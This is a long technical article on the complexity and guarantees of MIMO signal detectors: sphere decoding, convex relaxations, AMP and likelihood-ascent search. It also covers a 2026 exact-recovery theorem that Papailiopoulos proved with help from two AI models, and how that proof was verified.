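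In *An exponential lower bound on the expected complexity of sphere decoding* (2004), Jaldén and Ottersten called it a misconception that the average cost of sphere decoding grows polynomially with problem size. In 2005 they showed that this cost grows exponentially at every fixed SNR.

Hassibi and Vikalo's result and Jaldén and Ottersten's later one answer different questions, although popular accounts treat the second as refuting the first. TU Berlin's *ML Detection*, for example, says sphere decoding gave the illusion of practical ML detection until Jaldén and Ottersten clarified the matter. Hassibi and Vikalo evaluated their formula at sizes and SNRs that engineers used, and the later work does not contradict those values. Jaldén and Ottersten fixed the SNR and let N grow without limit, and they agreed that the complexity at moderate sizes is comparable to that of polynomial-time algorithms.

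The inference from those values to polynomial growth was wrong. Any complexity at a single size can be written as a power of N, so a complexity near N³ at every size in a table does not establish that the exponent stays near 3 at larger sizes. The word "polynomial" in the 2001 abstract encouraged that inference, and Vijayan still listed sphere decoding as polynomial on average in 2026. TU Berlin's *Chapter Summary* correctly describes the complexity as polynomial at practical SNRs and its growth as exponential at any fixed SNR.

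The thesis *Detection for multiple input multiple output channels* explains that both can hold because the exponential growth rate is positive at every finite SNR but small at high SNR, where the growth becomes noticeable only in large systems.

### The lower bound at the threshold

The result for fixed SNR doesn't settle the cost of exact recovery, because the threshold SNR rises with N. Papailiopoulos therefore goes back to the bound for finite N behind it. In the binary model here, the average cost C(N), counted in partial words that the decoder visits, satisfies

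$$C(N)\ \ge\ 2^{N/(4\rho+2)}-1.$$

A short calculation gives the same expression. Suppose the squared radius is N and the last k bits are picked at random. On average half of them are wrong, so the mean partial squared distance is k(1 + 2ρk/N), which is at most k(1 + 2ρ). By Markov's inequality, at least half of all 2^k partial words stay inside the sphere on average as long as k(1 + 2ρ) is at most N/2, so k can be as large as N/(4ρ + 2). There are 2 + 4 + … + 2^k partial words of length 1 to k, and half of that total is 2^k − 1, which is the bound apart from rounding k to a whole number.

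At ρ = 2 log N the exponent is of order N/log N, so the bound grows more slowly than an exponential in N but faster than any fixed power of N. To keep the bound polynomial, the SNR would have to grow almost in proportion to N instead of log N.

The bound is very loose, because replacing k/N by 1 throws away most of the surviving partial words. The average for a fixed squared radius of N can be calculated directly. Seethaler and Bölcskei derive the corresponding formula for complex signals, and for real bits it becomes

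$$\sum_{k=1}^{N}\sum_{d=0}^{k}\binom{k}{d}\;\mathbb{P}\left\{\chi^2_k\le\frac{N}{1+4\rho d/N}\right\},$$

where χ²_k is a sum of squares of k independent standard Gaussians. The binomial coefficient counts the partial words with d errors among k bits, and the probability is the chance that one of them stays inside the sphere. At ρ = 2 log N the values are:

| N | Lower bound | Average number of partial words in the sphere | N³ |
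|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.6 | about 140 | 4,096 |
| 64 | 2.5 | about 1.6 million | 262,144 |
| 1,000 | about 180,000 | more than 10^70 | 10^9 |
| 10,000 | about 2^132, or 6 × 10^39 | more than 10^600 | 10^12 |

These are calculations, not measured running times. A real search starts with a different radius and shrinks it to the cost of the best word, and choosing well which bits to fix first can shorten the search. The last column gives the scale of the fast detector's operation count. Visiting a partial word takes a number of operations roughly proportional to its length, so the columns are in different units, but this hardly affects the comparison for the two larger sizes.

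Written as powers of N, the averages are about N^1.8 at 16 bits, N^3.4 at 64 and more than N^23 at 1,000. Small systems show modest powers, as Hassibi and Vikalo found, and the exponential growth that Jaldén and Ottersten proved becomes apparent only in larger ones.

The bound is too weak to rule out sphere decoding for small systems. At N = 64 it guarantees only two or three partial words, and even at N = 1,000 it guarantees only 180,000, far below N³. The direct calculation does rule out sphere decoding at N = 1,000, at least in this plain form. At N = 64 the search would need on the order of 10^8 operations, a few hundred times as many as the fast detector, but an ordinary computer could still run it without a tight deadline. At N = 16 the two methods need about the same number of operations, so there is little reason to give up the exact answer. The new guarantee matters for systems with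 hundreds of bits or more, where exact search by this route is infeasible.

### Choosing between the two detectors

On a small system, the sphere decoder has the advantage of always finding the ML word. In the two-bit example with a first measurement of 1.1, it would have returned the transmitted word, which the fast detector missed.

The cap on flips makes the fast detector's running time predictable, but the sphere decoder's running time depends on the channel and the noise, and an unlucky draw can take far longer than average. *Tail Behavior of Sphere-Decoding Complexity in Random Lattices* (Seethaler, Jaldén and colleagues, 2009) shows, under fairly general assumptions, that for infinite lattices, where each unknown can be any integer, the volume of the lattice's basic cell alone determines how often very long searches occur. That volume is the absolute value of the determinant of the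 channel matrix. When it is close to zero, the lattice points are packed more densely, so the sphere contains more of them. When the unknowns are bits, the search is finite, but it can still visit up to 2^(N+1) − 2 partial words.

A receiver with a deadline could stop the search early and give up the exact answer. Wang and colleagues make this compromise easier to control by writing the radius as σ√(2 log K), where the designer chooses K. They show that the search visits fewer than NK partial words if σ is small enough compared with the diagonal entries of the triangular matrix. Performance ranges from that of successive cancellation at K = 1 to that of full ML detection when K is large enough. But with σ fixed, the squared radius reaches N only when log K = N/(2σ²), so exact search still needs K to grow exponentially with N.

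Below the threshold, exact search becomes slower and less useful. Halving the SNR at N = 10,000 raises the exponent in the lower bound from 132 to 257, because wrong bits add less to the partial distances and the decoder prunes later. The search still returns the ML word, but for large N that word almost certainly contains at least one error. The fast detector still finishes in O(N³) operations, but Papailiopoulos's theorem no longer guarantees that it returns the transmitted word or the ML word.

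## Faster detectors and what had been proved about them

Engineers built many faster detectors for cases where an exact search takes too much computation, and several perform almost as well as ML detection in simulations. As far as Papailiopoulos knows, only one of them had been proved to recover every bit on a square Gaussian channel when the SNR grows like log N, and it needed twice the SNR of ML detection. The other theorems concern average error rates, nearly optimal objective values or channels with extra structure.

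### Box relaxation

The *box relaxation* lets each unknown take any value between −1 and 1. It finds the point in this N-dimensional box with the lowest cost and rounds each coordinate to its sign. The cost function and the box are both convex, so every local minimum is global, and standard solvers find one in polynomial time.

The box relaxation uses part of the constraint that the linear estimate ignores. In the two-bit example with measurements (1.3, 2.7), zero-forcing set bit 2 to 2.7 and LMMSE set it to 1.34, and both got bit 1 wrong as a result. The box limits bit 2 to 1. Subtracting 1 from the first measurement leaves 0.3 for bit 1, so the relaxation returns (0.3, 1), which rounds to the transmitted word.

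A rough count shows how well this works on a large channel. At high SNR, the noise pushes about half of the coordinates outwards, past their true value of +1 or −1, and the box holds these at exactly the right value. The other half remain free. The receiver is then in effect using N measurements to solve for N/2 unknowns by zero-forcing, and separating those unknowns from one another uses up half of each bit's energy. The error rate per bit is therefore about Q(√(ρ/2)), compared with Q(√ρ) for ML detection. Setting N Q(√(ρ/2)) equal to one gives

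$$\rho = 4\log N - 2\log\log N + O(1).$$

Hu and Lu proved in 2020 that the box relaxation goes from failure to exact recovery at this SNR, which is twice the SNR at which ML detection does so, or 3 decibels higher. Some reports wrongly described this factor of two as a difference in running time.

At N = 10,000, 4 log N is 36.8, or 15.7 decibels. At the ML threshold of 18.4, the formula predicts about 12 wrong bits in 10,000, a low error rate that still leaves an error in nearly every block. Because Hu and Lu located the transition exactly, a better analysis of the box relaxation could not have moved the transition down to 2 log N. Reaching the ML threshold required a different detector, or at least a second stage.

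### Semidefinite relaxation, random sampling and CLuP

The maximum-likelihood objective depends only on a word's bits and on the products of pairs of bits. The *semidefinite relaxation* arranges the bits and products in a matrix with 1s on the diagonal, because every bit squared is 1. It searches all positive semidefinite matrices with that diagonal, including many that no word produces, and rounds the best one to a word. The problem is again convex, but it has about N²/2 unknowns instead of N.

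Kisialiou and Luo, and separately So, proved in 2010 that the resulting cost is probably not too far above the minimum. This result is too weak to guarantee exact recovery. At N = 10,000 and the threshold SNR, one wrong bit typically raises the cost by less than 1 per cent, so a word within 1 per cent of the minimum can still contain an error. Jaldén and Ottersten showed in 2008 that, for a system of fixed size, the error rates of the relaxation and ML detection fall with the same power of the SNR. Later papers gave conditions on the channel and noise under which the relaxation returns exactly the ML word. Papailiopoulos notes that none of this work proves exact recovery on the square Gaussian channel at any SNR of order log N.

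Markov-chain detectors change bits at random. At each step, a Gibbs sampler picks a bit, compares how well its two values fit the received signal with all other bits held fixed, and chooses between them at random, favouring the better fit. A temperature setting controls how strongly it favours that value. At temperature zero, the sampler always takes the better fit, so it becomes a form of likelihood-ascent search and can get stuck in a local optimum. At a high temperature, it moves among the 2^N words with little regard to how well they fit.

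If the sampler runs for long enough, the share of time it spends at each word approaches a fixed value. Hassibi and colleagues found a temperature at which, for SNRs on the 2 log N scale, the best word's share is at least 1 divided by some power of N. A sampler that settled quickly would therefore find the ML word in polynomial time, but nobody has proved that it settles quickly on square Gaussian channels. The new theorem leaves this *mixing time* problem open because it rules out false stopping points only near the transmitted word. A sampler that starts far from that word could stay far from it for a very long time.

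Stojnic's CLuP ("controlled loosening-up", 2019) again searches the box, this time for the longest vector whose residual stays below a chosen limit. The longest vectors in the box are its corners, which are the valid words. CLuP solves a series of convex problems, and Stojnic reported that few are needed in practice. His analysis predicts bit error rates at fixed SNR and follows individual iterations, but it does not bound the total number of iterations or prove exact recovery as the SNR grows with N.

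Exact-recovery theorems exist for some fast detectors, but their assumptions exclude this channel. Liu and colleagues proved one in 2017 for a generalised power method, assuming more than 320 measurements per bit. Khan and Slock's 2003 method finds the exact ML word in polynomial time if the channel's rank stays fixed as the number of bits grows, but the square channel has rank N, which grows with the number of bits.

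Theorems from statistics also do not cover this detection problem. Writing the bits as 0 and 1 turns detection into a regression problem in which, for a balanced word, half the coefficients are nonzero. Gao and Zhang (2022) proved exact recovery for an iterative regression method, but only when the nonzero coefficients are fewer than half of the total and far fewer than the measurements.

### Likelihood-ascent search before 2026

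Likelihood-ascent search is nearly the same as the detector in the new theorem. Vardhan and colleagues trace it to algorithms for restoring digital images with Hopfield networks, an early kind of neural network. Sun applied those algorithms to CDMA and reported that the search could approach the bit error rate of ML detection with more than 500 users.

Vardhan and colleagues brought the method to MIMO in 2008. They simulated links that send one bit per antenna at an SNR of 20 decibels, starting the search from the matched filter:

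| Antennas at each end | Bit error rate, matched filter alone | Bit error rate after the search |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 7.5 × 10⁻² | 7 × 10⁻³ |
| 60 | 8 × 10⁻² | 9 × 10⁻⁶ |

The matched filter does slightly worse on the larger system, but the search does almost 800 times better. With 200 antennas at each end, the detector performed nearly as well as 200 links that did not interfere with one another. With 600 antennas and an error-correcting code, it came within about 4.6 decibels of the theoretical capacity.

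This setting is easier than the one in the theorem. Each measurement is complex, which gives two real measurements per bit, and 20 decibels is far above the ML threshold. By the union bound for these links, ML detection with 60 antennas fails on fewer than one block in 10²³. The remaining error rate of 9 × 10⁻⁶ therefore comes almost entirely from searches that stop at a wrong word. The simulations are good evidence that false stopping points become rarer as systems grow, but they also confirm that a search from a poor start can get stuck.

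Starting the search from a better estimate lowers its error rate. *Sequential likelihood ascent search detector for massive MIMO systems* (2018) compares starts from the matched filter, zero-forcing and MMSE, and finds that the matched filter gives the highest error rate as the SNR rises. It also finds that the search takes less computation than a zero-forcing or MMSE start. This agrees with the operation counts for the new detector, where stage 1 accounts for almost all the work.

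Mohammed and colleagues came closest to the detector that Papailiopoulos analysed. Their detector compares all possible single-symbol changes, makes the best one, and repeats until no change helps. In their simulations, it starts from the MMSE estimate. When each symbol is +1 or −1, their detector is the same as the new one except that it has no 1/N tolerance and no cap on flips.

They simulated 4-QAM, in which each antenna sends two bits, so the number of bits equals the number of real measurements, as in the theorem. ML detection was too slow to simulate at these sizes, so they compared the search with a single link free of interference and fading, which needs an SNR of about 9.8 decibels for a bit error rate of one in a thousand. The SNR the search needed for the same error rate approached that value as the system grew to hundreds of dimensions. Below about ten antennas, adding antennas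 made the search worse, which they could not explain theoretically. An error rate of one in a thousand is also far from exact recovery.

### The gap in the 2008 theorem

Mohammed and colleagues also stated a theorem that the error probability of the search converges to that of ML detection as the number of antennas grows. If their proof were complete, little would have been left to prove in 2026.

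Their argument starts with a fixed word at which no single flip lowers the cost. The columns of a large Gaussian matrix are nearly orthogonal, so flipping several bits together changes the cost by roughly the sum of the separate changes. Flipping a group of bits therefore shouldn't lower the cost either, and the word is the ML word with probability tending to one. The search stops only at such words, so they conclude that it returns the ML word.

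The last step fails because the word where the search ends depends on the channel and the noise, so a bound for a fixed word does not apply to it. Suppose that at N = 100 each word had a 2⁻⁵⁰ chance, about one in 10¹⁵, of being a false stopping point. With 2¹⁰⁰ words, a transmission would have about 10¹⁵ false stopping points on average, and the search could end at any of them.

The proof has a similar difficulty even for a single word. It bounds the overlaps within one group of columns at a time, but the word is the ML word only if no group of flips, of any size, lowers the objective. The overlaps are negligible in total for a group picked in advance, but not for every one of the 2^N possible groups.

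The statement about whole words is also less informative than it looks if the SNR stays fixed as N grows, because the failure probabilities of ML detection and of the search then both converge to one, as they would even for a poor search. The version for bit error rates is more informative, but it relies on the same faulty step. Papailiopoulos repairs the argument only for SNRs of at least 2 log N, using bounds that hold simultaneously for all words near the transmitted one.

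### Message passing and the prediction from physics

Meanwhile, researchers in statistical physics and information theory had used a different approach to predict the 2 log N threshold, without proving exact recovery. *The Decoupling Principle* (Müller, 2026) explains the link to physics. Expanding the ML cost gives the energy of a magnet whose atoms each point up or down. The matrix HᵀH determines how strongly each pair of atoms interacts, and Hᵀy acts as an external magnetic field. The ML word is the arrangement with the lowest energy.

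Physicists study such systems with the *replica method*, a powerful calculation that is not a proof. Tanaka (2002) and Guo and Verdú (2005) used it to predict the lowest error rates any CDMA detector could achieve in a large system. Barbier and colleagues later proved the corresponding formulas for models that include this one, under a condition on how many solutions one equation has.

Approximate message passing (AMP) is an algorithm that can reach those error rates. Write A = H/√N and ỹ = y/√ρ, and start from the estimate x⁰ = 0. Each round computes

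$$r^t=\tilde y-Ax^t+c_t\,r^{t-1},\qquad u^t=x^t+A^{\mathsf T}r^t,\qquad x^{t+1}_i=\tanh\!\left(u^t_i/\tau_t^2\right).$$

The vector r is a residual, u is a corrected estimate of the bits, and tanh pulls each entry of u towards −1 or +1 according to how certain its sign is. The unusual term is c_t r^{t−1}, the *Onsager correction*, where c_t is the average slope of the tanh step in the previous round. Each estimate already depends on A, and multiplying by A and Aᵀ again feeds its errors back into the next estimate. TU Berlin describes the correction as removing the bias that this feedback causes. Without that bias, each entry of u behaves like the true bit plus independent Gaussian noise of variance τ_t².

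That makes the progress of the algorithm predictable. The noise in the next round is the channel noise plus the remaining error in the estimate:

$$\tau_{t+1}^2=\frac1\rho+\text{mean squared error of }x^{t+1}.$$

This recursion is called *state evolution*. At N = 10,000 and ρ = 18.4, it gives these values for the signs of u:

| Round | Noise variance τ² | Share of bits wrong | Expected wrong bits in 10,000 |
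|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.05 | 16.5% | 1,650 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 8.3% | 830 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 3.3% | 330 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.5% | 54 |
| 5 | 0.07 | 0.009% | 0.9 |
| 6 | 0.055 | 0.0009% | 0.09 |

These values are calculated, not simulated. The first round is the matched filter, which has an error rate of about 16 per cent. By the sixth round, the remaining error in the estimate is negligible and τ² is close to 1/ρ, so the error rate is about Q(√ρ). The expected number of wrong bits is therefore N Q(√ρ), the same expression as in the calculation with one-bit neighbours. AMP theory thus predicts the same threshold as for ML detection, with the same log log N correction.

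AMP would also be faster than the detector in the theorem. Each round consists mainly of two matrix-vector multiplications, which together take about 4N² operations. At N = 10,000, six rounds take around 2.4 × 10⁹ operations, compared with 1.3 × 10¹² for stage 1 of the new detector.

### How much of the result was already known

The prediction led to a public discussion of how new the result was. Florent Krzakala, a physicist and one of Barbier's co-authors on the proof of the replica formulas, published an article on X on 9 August 2026 titled *MIMO, AMP, replicas, and what AI may really have changed*. Papailiopoulos cites the article for the AMP prediction and its relation to exact recovery. In the paper's acknowledgements, Papailiopoulos also thanks Krzakala, Lenka Zdeborová and Andrea Montanari, a co-inventor of AMP, for public comments that sharpened its comparison with this earlier work.

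The earlier theory gives good reason to think that experts should not have been surprised. It predicted where the threshold lies, down to the log log N term, and included a fast algorithm whose predicted error rate was low enough. Bayati and Montanari had also proved in 2011 that state evolution correctly tracks the average behaviour of AMP over any fixed number of rounds at a fixed SNR. Papailiopoulos calls the prediction "genuine prior understanding" and does not claim to have introduced the threshold scale, local search or the idea of cleaning up a rough first estimate.

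Polynomial-time relaxations had also reached the sharp threshold for exact recovery in two related problems, community detection in networks and *Z₂ synchronization*. In Z₂ synchronization, the task is to recover a list of signs from noisy products of pairs of them. But a MIMO receiver observes noisy sums of all the signs, and nobody had extended those proofs to this case.

Papailiopoulos replies that the AMP theorems describe the average error as N grows, with the SNR and the number of rounds held fixed. Exact recovery requires zero errors at an SNR that grows with N. Even if the theorems predict the average error correctly, a few bits in every block could still be wrong.

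One way to close the gap would be to prove that each bit's error probability under AMP is much smaller than 1/N when ρ is near 2 log N. The proof would also have to control the number of rounds if that number grows with N. Bao, Han and Xu (2025) developed a more precise theory of AMP that describes individual coordinates at finite N. Papailiopoulos thinks a proof along these lines is plausible but knows of no published one.

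Papailiopoulos is right on the narrow point that the 2026 theorem does not follow from the earlier ones. The missing step is substantial, because stage 1 needs only the kind of average bound that AMP theory is good at providing, while most of the proof goes into showing that stage 2 removes the last errors. The stage 2 bounds hold for any start with few enough wrong bits, so AMP could in principle replace the linear estimate.

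Because of the physicists' work, AMP was already expected to work near 2 log N. The improvement from 4 log N to 2 log N thus halves the SNR in the best proven guarantee for a fast detector, but not the SNR that fast detectors were thought to need. The theorem confirmed that a fast detector can work near 2 log N, though for a different algorithm that is slower than AMP.

The table compares the detectors on the square Gaussian channel. The thresholds are to first order and refer to exact recovery of all N bits.

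| Detector | Proven threshold | Cost | Type of guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive ML search | 2 log N | 2^N candidates | Always finds the ML word |
| Sphere decoding | 2 log N | On average at least 2^(N/(4ρ+2)) − 1 partial words | Always finds the ML word |
| Box relaxation | 4 log N | Polynomial | Exact recovery with probability tending to one |
| Semidefinite relaxation | None | Polynomial | Bounds on the cost, error decay at fixed size, and conditions for returning the ML word |
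| Markov-chain sampling | None | Unknown, because the mixing time is open | The best word has a share of at least 1/(a power of N) in the long run |
| CLuP | None | Few iterations in practice, no proven total | Analysis of bit error rates at fixed SNR |
| Earlier likelihood-ascent search | None | About N³ operations in simulations | Simulated error rates, and a convergence theorem with a gap in its proof |
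| AMP | None, though theory predicts 2 log N | About 4N² operations per round | Average error at fixed SNR |
| Rounded LMMSE with single-bit descent | 2 log N | O(N³) operations | Exact recovery with probability tending to one, for every transmitted word |

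## How two AI models produced the proof and how it was checked

Papailiopoulos first worked on this problem in 2009, as a first-year doctoral student. According to 量子位, which relays his account, the problem was the subject of his first paper, the 2010 study of Markov-chain detectors, and the attempt failed. Nobody could show that the chain settles quickly, so the method had no guaranteed running time. In the same year, he and George Karystinos published a polynomial-time detector for receivers that don't know the channel, and it always finds the ML word. But Papailiopoulos notes that its running time stays polynomial only if a certain matrix rank is fixed as the message gets longer, and on the square channel the corresponding rank is N.

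In the summer of 2026 he gave the problem to GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5. Each soon produced a full draft proof of exact recovery at 2 log N, but for a different detector. GPT-5.6 analysed AMP, while Fable 5 analysed rounded LMMSE followed by greedy bit flips.

He chose Fable's draft, although AMP is the faster algorithm, probably because he could not have checked the AMP proof. 量子位 reports that he had never mastered the methods for analysing AMP. It is unclear whether the AMP draft was correct. He had not published it by September, so it does not count as a second proof of the theorem.

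### A week of simplification

Papailiopoulos then asked GPT-5.6 to check Fable's draft and repair its gaps. It did, but 量子位 calls the repaired proof a wall of symbols. Variables referred to other variables, which referred to still more, and the argument relied heavily on tools from matrix analysis that he did not understand. For several days he had the two models simplify each other's arguments. They could change anything, as long as he could follow the result and the proof still reached 2 log N.

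That condition ruled out the easiest simplification, which was to use rough bounds everywhere. The published proof uses rough bounds far from the transmitted word and much sharper ones near it. Dropping the sharper bounds would remove the most delicate part of the argument, but the same union bound would then work only above an SNR of about 160 log N, 40 times the SNR at which the box relaxation already had a guarantee. Tighter constants would lower that figure to any fixed multiple of log N above 2, such as 2.01 log N, but not to 2 log N itself.

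Papailiopoulos says the whole process took seven days. The half of the proof that shows the detector works fills about 30 pages, but its tools are mostly old and standard. For example, the formula for removing one row from the channel matrix comes from a 1950 article by Sherman and Morrison, and the paper also cites a 1941 article by Robert Gordon on the tail of the Gaussian distribution. Papailiopoulos introduces each lemma with the question it answers, such as how close rounded LMMSE gets to the transmitted bits.

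### Why he declined to use Lean

Lean is a proof checker, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed logical rules. Someone first has to translate the theorem and its proof into Lean's formal language. 量子位 reports that Papailiopoulos refused to do this because he doesn't know Lean. He would have had no way to find any mistakes in the translation.

Mistranslation into Lean is a real risk for the statement of the theorem, but much less of one for the proof. If Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement is true, even if the translator departed from the original argument. Lean does not check whether the formal statement matches the intended theorem. A mismatch would be easy to introduce in the MIMO theorem, because the SNR condition uses the natural logarithm and the cap on flips uses the base-2 logarithm. A translator who used base 2 in both places would state a threshold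 of 2.89 ln N, which is 1.6 decibels too high, and Lean would still accept a valid proof of that weaker theorem.

The same question arose on a much larger scale in October 2026, when OpenAI released hundreds of AI-written preprints on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reported four days later that 42 per cent came with a complete Lean certificate. Nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

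Even so, a Lean version would have left much less to check. A reader who knows Lean would have had to compare only the definitions and the theorem statement with the paper, instead of following 30 pages of argument. Formalizing the claim of O(N³) operations would have taken extra work, since it requires a model of a computer that handles real numbers exactly. Papailiopoulos would also have had to trust that reader's judgement, whereas he could check a proof on paper himself.

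He says he has verified the entire argument. Checking by hand covers both the statement and the proof as other researchers will read them, but a reader can accept a step that only looks right. Mohammed and colleagues' 2008 theorem has a gap at such a step, which proof-checking software would have rejected.

A person can also verify every line of a proof without understanding why it works. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow recalls spending many hours in 1985 on a handwritten proof by Johan Håstad. He believed he had checked every step, but he could not explain the intuition when his adviser asked for it. This was less likely to happen here because, during the week of simplification, Papailiopoulos kept asking for changes until he could follow the argument. Fortnow also assumes each new proof is wrong until he is convinced otherwise,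 which is harder for an author who has wanted the result for 17 years.

Some evidence for the theorem doesn't depend on anyone's reading of the proof. AMP theory predicts the same threshold, and the Marchenko–Pastur law implies that the squared error of stage 1 is well below the proof's bound. This agreement makes a wrong constant unlikely, but it could not reveal a missing step in the argument about the search.

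Nobody appears to have published an independent line-by-line check, a Lean version or a correction of the proof between September and early December 2026. Small repairs would not be unusual. In the four days after OpenAI released a set of proofs in October, three were withdrawn and 14 others needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for frontier mathematics.

### What changed between August and September

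A draft was already circulating when 量子位 described the proof on 9 August. The September paper cites Krzakala's article on AMP, which appeared on X on 9 August, so at least the passages that refer to it were written after the announcement. The public comments that Papailiopoulos acknowledges also improved the comparisons with the proven replica formulas and Z₂ synchronization.

In its history of the problem, 量子位 correctly lists AMP among the approaches that nobody had proved to reach 2 log N, but doesn't mention that AMP theory had predicted this threshold. The September abstract mentions the prediction and explains that the prediction alone does not guarantee that every bit is right.

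Other researchers also helped, though it is less clear when. Christos Thrampoulidis discussed the box relaxation with Papailiopoulos, David Tse stressed that the result concerns uncoded transmission, and Babak Hassibi raised questions about extensions and Markov-chain methods.

The September paper also has an appendix that looks for the same theorem under other names. This matters because a correct proof can still repeat a known result, and the MIMO model also appears in coding theory, CDMA and regression. Papailiopoulos found several close matches, each of which falls short for a specific reason:

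- Joseph and Barron (2012) studied codes that add up columns of a Gaussian matrix, one from each section of it. With one column per section and a free choice of sign, this is the MIMO model. Their reliability theorem requires the number of columns in each section to grow with the number of sections, so it excludes this case.
- Liu, Hsieh and Venkataramanan (2024) covered a CDMA system with the same probability distribution. Their theorem gives average error rates at fixed SNR.
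- Gamarnik and colleagues (2021) recovered every coefficient of a regression problem in polynomial time. With only N measurements, their method provably tolerates just an exponentially small amount of noise. On their scale, the noise at N = 10,000 and the threshold SNR has a standard deviation of about 23.

The proof may have changed too. 量子位 wrote in August that at every wrong word the search can reach, some flip lowers the cost by an amount that does not vanish as N grows. In the September version, the guaranteed decrease at the threshold is 8/(log N)^(1/4), which tends to zero. That proof allows a relative error of 1/(log N)^(5/4) near the transmitted word. Replacing the exponent 5/4 with 1 would give a guaranteed decrease of 8 for every large N. The August draft may have used 1, or 量子位 may have simplified the claim.

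### One author and an old detector

In a footnote on the first page, Papailiopoulos credits GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 with proving the results and writing the first draft. He chose the problem, guided the models through several rounds of simplification, "verified all mathematical arguments" and edited the text, for which he takes full responsibility. The footnote does not divide the credit between the two models. According to 量子位, Fable 5 chose the detector and produced the original argument, and GPT-5.6 made the repairs, but the models rewrote each other's work for days, so it would be hard to assign individual steps to either.

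His contribution included choosing a question that AI could now answer. *US Professor Uses AI to Solve 25-Year-Old Wireless Problem* (Sakthivel, 2026) reports his remark on X that few researchers were still pursuing it. He also decided what would count as a finished proof, and his insistence on both 2 log N and readability determined much of its final form.

Papailiopoulos is the paper's only author, although some press descriptions suggest a research team. The University of Wisconsin-Madison's press summary attributes the work to "researchers" at the university and says that he led it. On the paper, he lists Microsoft Research before the university. In the acknowledgements, he thanks twelve people for conversations, comments, encouragement and mentorship, including Jy-yong Sohn, who read an early draft, but he doesn't credit any of them with part of the proof.

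The AI models worked on the proof and never decoded a signal. 量子位 correctly described the detector as an old algorithm already in use, and Papailiopoulos himself writes that it "is classical". A receiver that used it would solve a linear system and compare costs, without running an AI model. Other accounts give the impression that AI invented a new way to decode signals. Sakthivel writes that researchers "found a way around the computational bottleneck" and that the models could explore promising possibilities instead of checking every signal combination.

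## What the theorem guarantees and where it is silent

The theorem guarantees that for any tolerated failure rate, such as one in a thousand blocks, there is a size N₀ above which the detector fails less often than that. The same N₀ works for every transmitted word and every SNR of at least 2 log N, so the SNR may vary with N in any way as long as it never drops below 2 log N. The theorem does not specify how large N₀ is.

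### A word chosen without seeing the channel

The theorem covers each word separately, not all words at once on a single draw of channel and noise. A short calculation shows that Papailiopoulos's stage 1 bound could not hold for all words at once, because every large Gaussian channel has some words for which the linear estimate is poor.

Let v be the direction that H stretches least, and suppose the transmitter sends the word formed by the signs of v's entries. For a typical channel, a fraction 2/π, or about 64 per cent, of this word's squared length lies along v, and the LMMSE estimate loses nearly all of that part. Wherever an entry of v is larger in magnitude than about 1.25/√N, the lost part is larger than the bit, and the estimate has the wrong sign. At ρ = 2 log N, the share of wrong bits for this word tends to 21 per cent as N grows, whereas for a word chosen in advance it tends to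 zero.

The bounds for stage 2 could be extended to all words at once. For each set of k wrong bits, the proof would have to cover all 2^k patterns of true signs, but the k! in the union bound offsets that factor. The search would then succeed for every word if it started close enough. With a fifth of the bits wrong, it starts too far away once N is very large, and the theorem doesn't establish where it ends up. A transmitter that doesn't know the channel could pick a word that leads to such a start only by accident, but the theorem doesn't cover a transmitter that adapts its word to the channel.

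The proof also bounds the errors of stage 1 separately for each SNR ρ, although on a good draw the stage 2 bounds hold for every ρ from 2 log N upwards. So if a receiver recovers a block at one SNR, the theorem doesn't guarantee that it would recover the same block at a higher SNR with the same channel and noise.

### What it means to match maximum likelihood

Earlier papers had claimed ML performance in polynomial time. The title of Stojnic's 2019 paper on CLuP includes the phrase "exact MIMO ML in polynomial time", and in 2023 Liu, Ma and Tafazolli claimed ML performance with complexity of order N². Both analyses concern error rates at fixed SNR. Papailiopoulos adds that the 2023 paper does not analyze how its iterations behave or bound their total number.

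In the new theorem, matching ML means that the two detectors have the same threshold for exact recovery, to first order. They can still return different words, and the fast detector can even be right when ML detection is wrong. Take N = 2 and ρ = 2, so that the scale factors disappear as before, and let

$$H=\begin{pmatrix}1&-3\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad x^*=(1,1),\qquad y=(0.8,\ 1.4).$$

The linear estimate is about (0.45, 0.03), which rounds to the transmitted word, (1, 1). The ML objective is 8.0 at that word and 16.0 and 23.2 at its two neighbours, so the fast detector stops there. It gets both bits right because it never evaluates (−1, −1), where the objective is only 7.2. ML detection returns (−1, −1) and gets both bits wrong.

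The theorem also does not guarantee that the two detectors fail equally often. At ρ = 2 log N, the failure probability of ML detection shrinks roughly as 1/√(log N). The theorem would still be true if the fast detector failed a hundred times as often, because its failure probability would also tend to zero.

The published bound also doesn't improve with extra power. At N = 10,000, doubling ρ from 18.4 to 36.8 cuts the expected number of one-bit neighbours that fit the received signal better than the transmitted word from 0.09 to about 0.000006, but the bound on stage 1 is 2/(log N)^(1/4) at both SNRs. Engineers usually compare detectors by how many extra decibels one needs to reach a given error rate, and the theorem doesn't give that number. When ρ is below 2 log N, it doesn't bound the fast detector's bit error rate either.

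### The window below 2 log N

The theorem proves that every detector fails only up to 2 log N − log log N − s_N, where s_N may grow as slowly as one likes. It doesn't cover either detector between that point and 2 log N. In that gap, it doesn't support 量子位's statement that even ML detection starts to make mistakes below 2 log N. For very large N, the one-bit calculation suggests that ML detection still makes no mistakes just below 2 log N, since it puts the transition about log log N lower.

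The window becomes negligible relative to 2 log N as N grows, but not at practical sizes. With s_N = 7.6, which reduces the main term of the failure proof to 1 per cent, the window at N = 10,000 runs from 8.6 to 18.4. Even without the proof's other margins, the window is 3.3 decibels wide, which is more than the gap between the first-order thresholds of the box relaxation and ML detection.

Most of the change from failure to success probably happens within this range of ρ. If single-bit flips determine whether ML detection succeeds, and they occur nearly independently, then at N = 10,000 it succeeds on about 5 per cent of blocks at ρ = 11.8, 40 per cent at 14, 73 per cent at 16 and 91 per cent at 18.4.

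Hu and Lu settled the corresponding window for the box relaxation. They proved that at

$$\rho=4\log N-2\log\log N-2\log 4\pi+4x,$$

with x held fixed, the probability of exact recovery tends to exp(−e^(−x)), a curve known as the Gumbel distribution. The one-bit calculation predicts the same curve for ML detection at

$$\rho=2\log N-\log\log N-\log 4\pi+2x.$$

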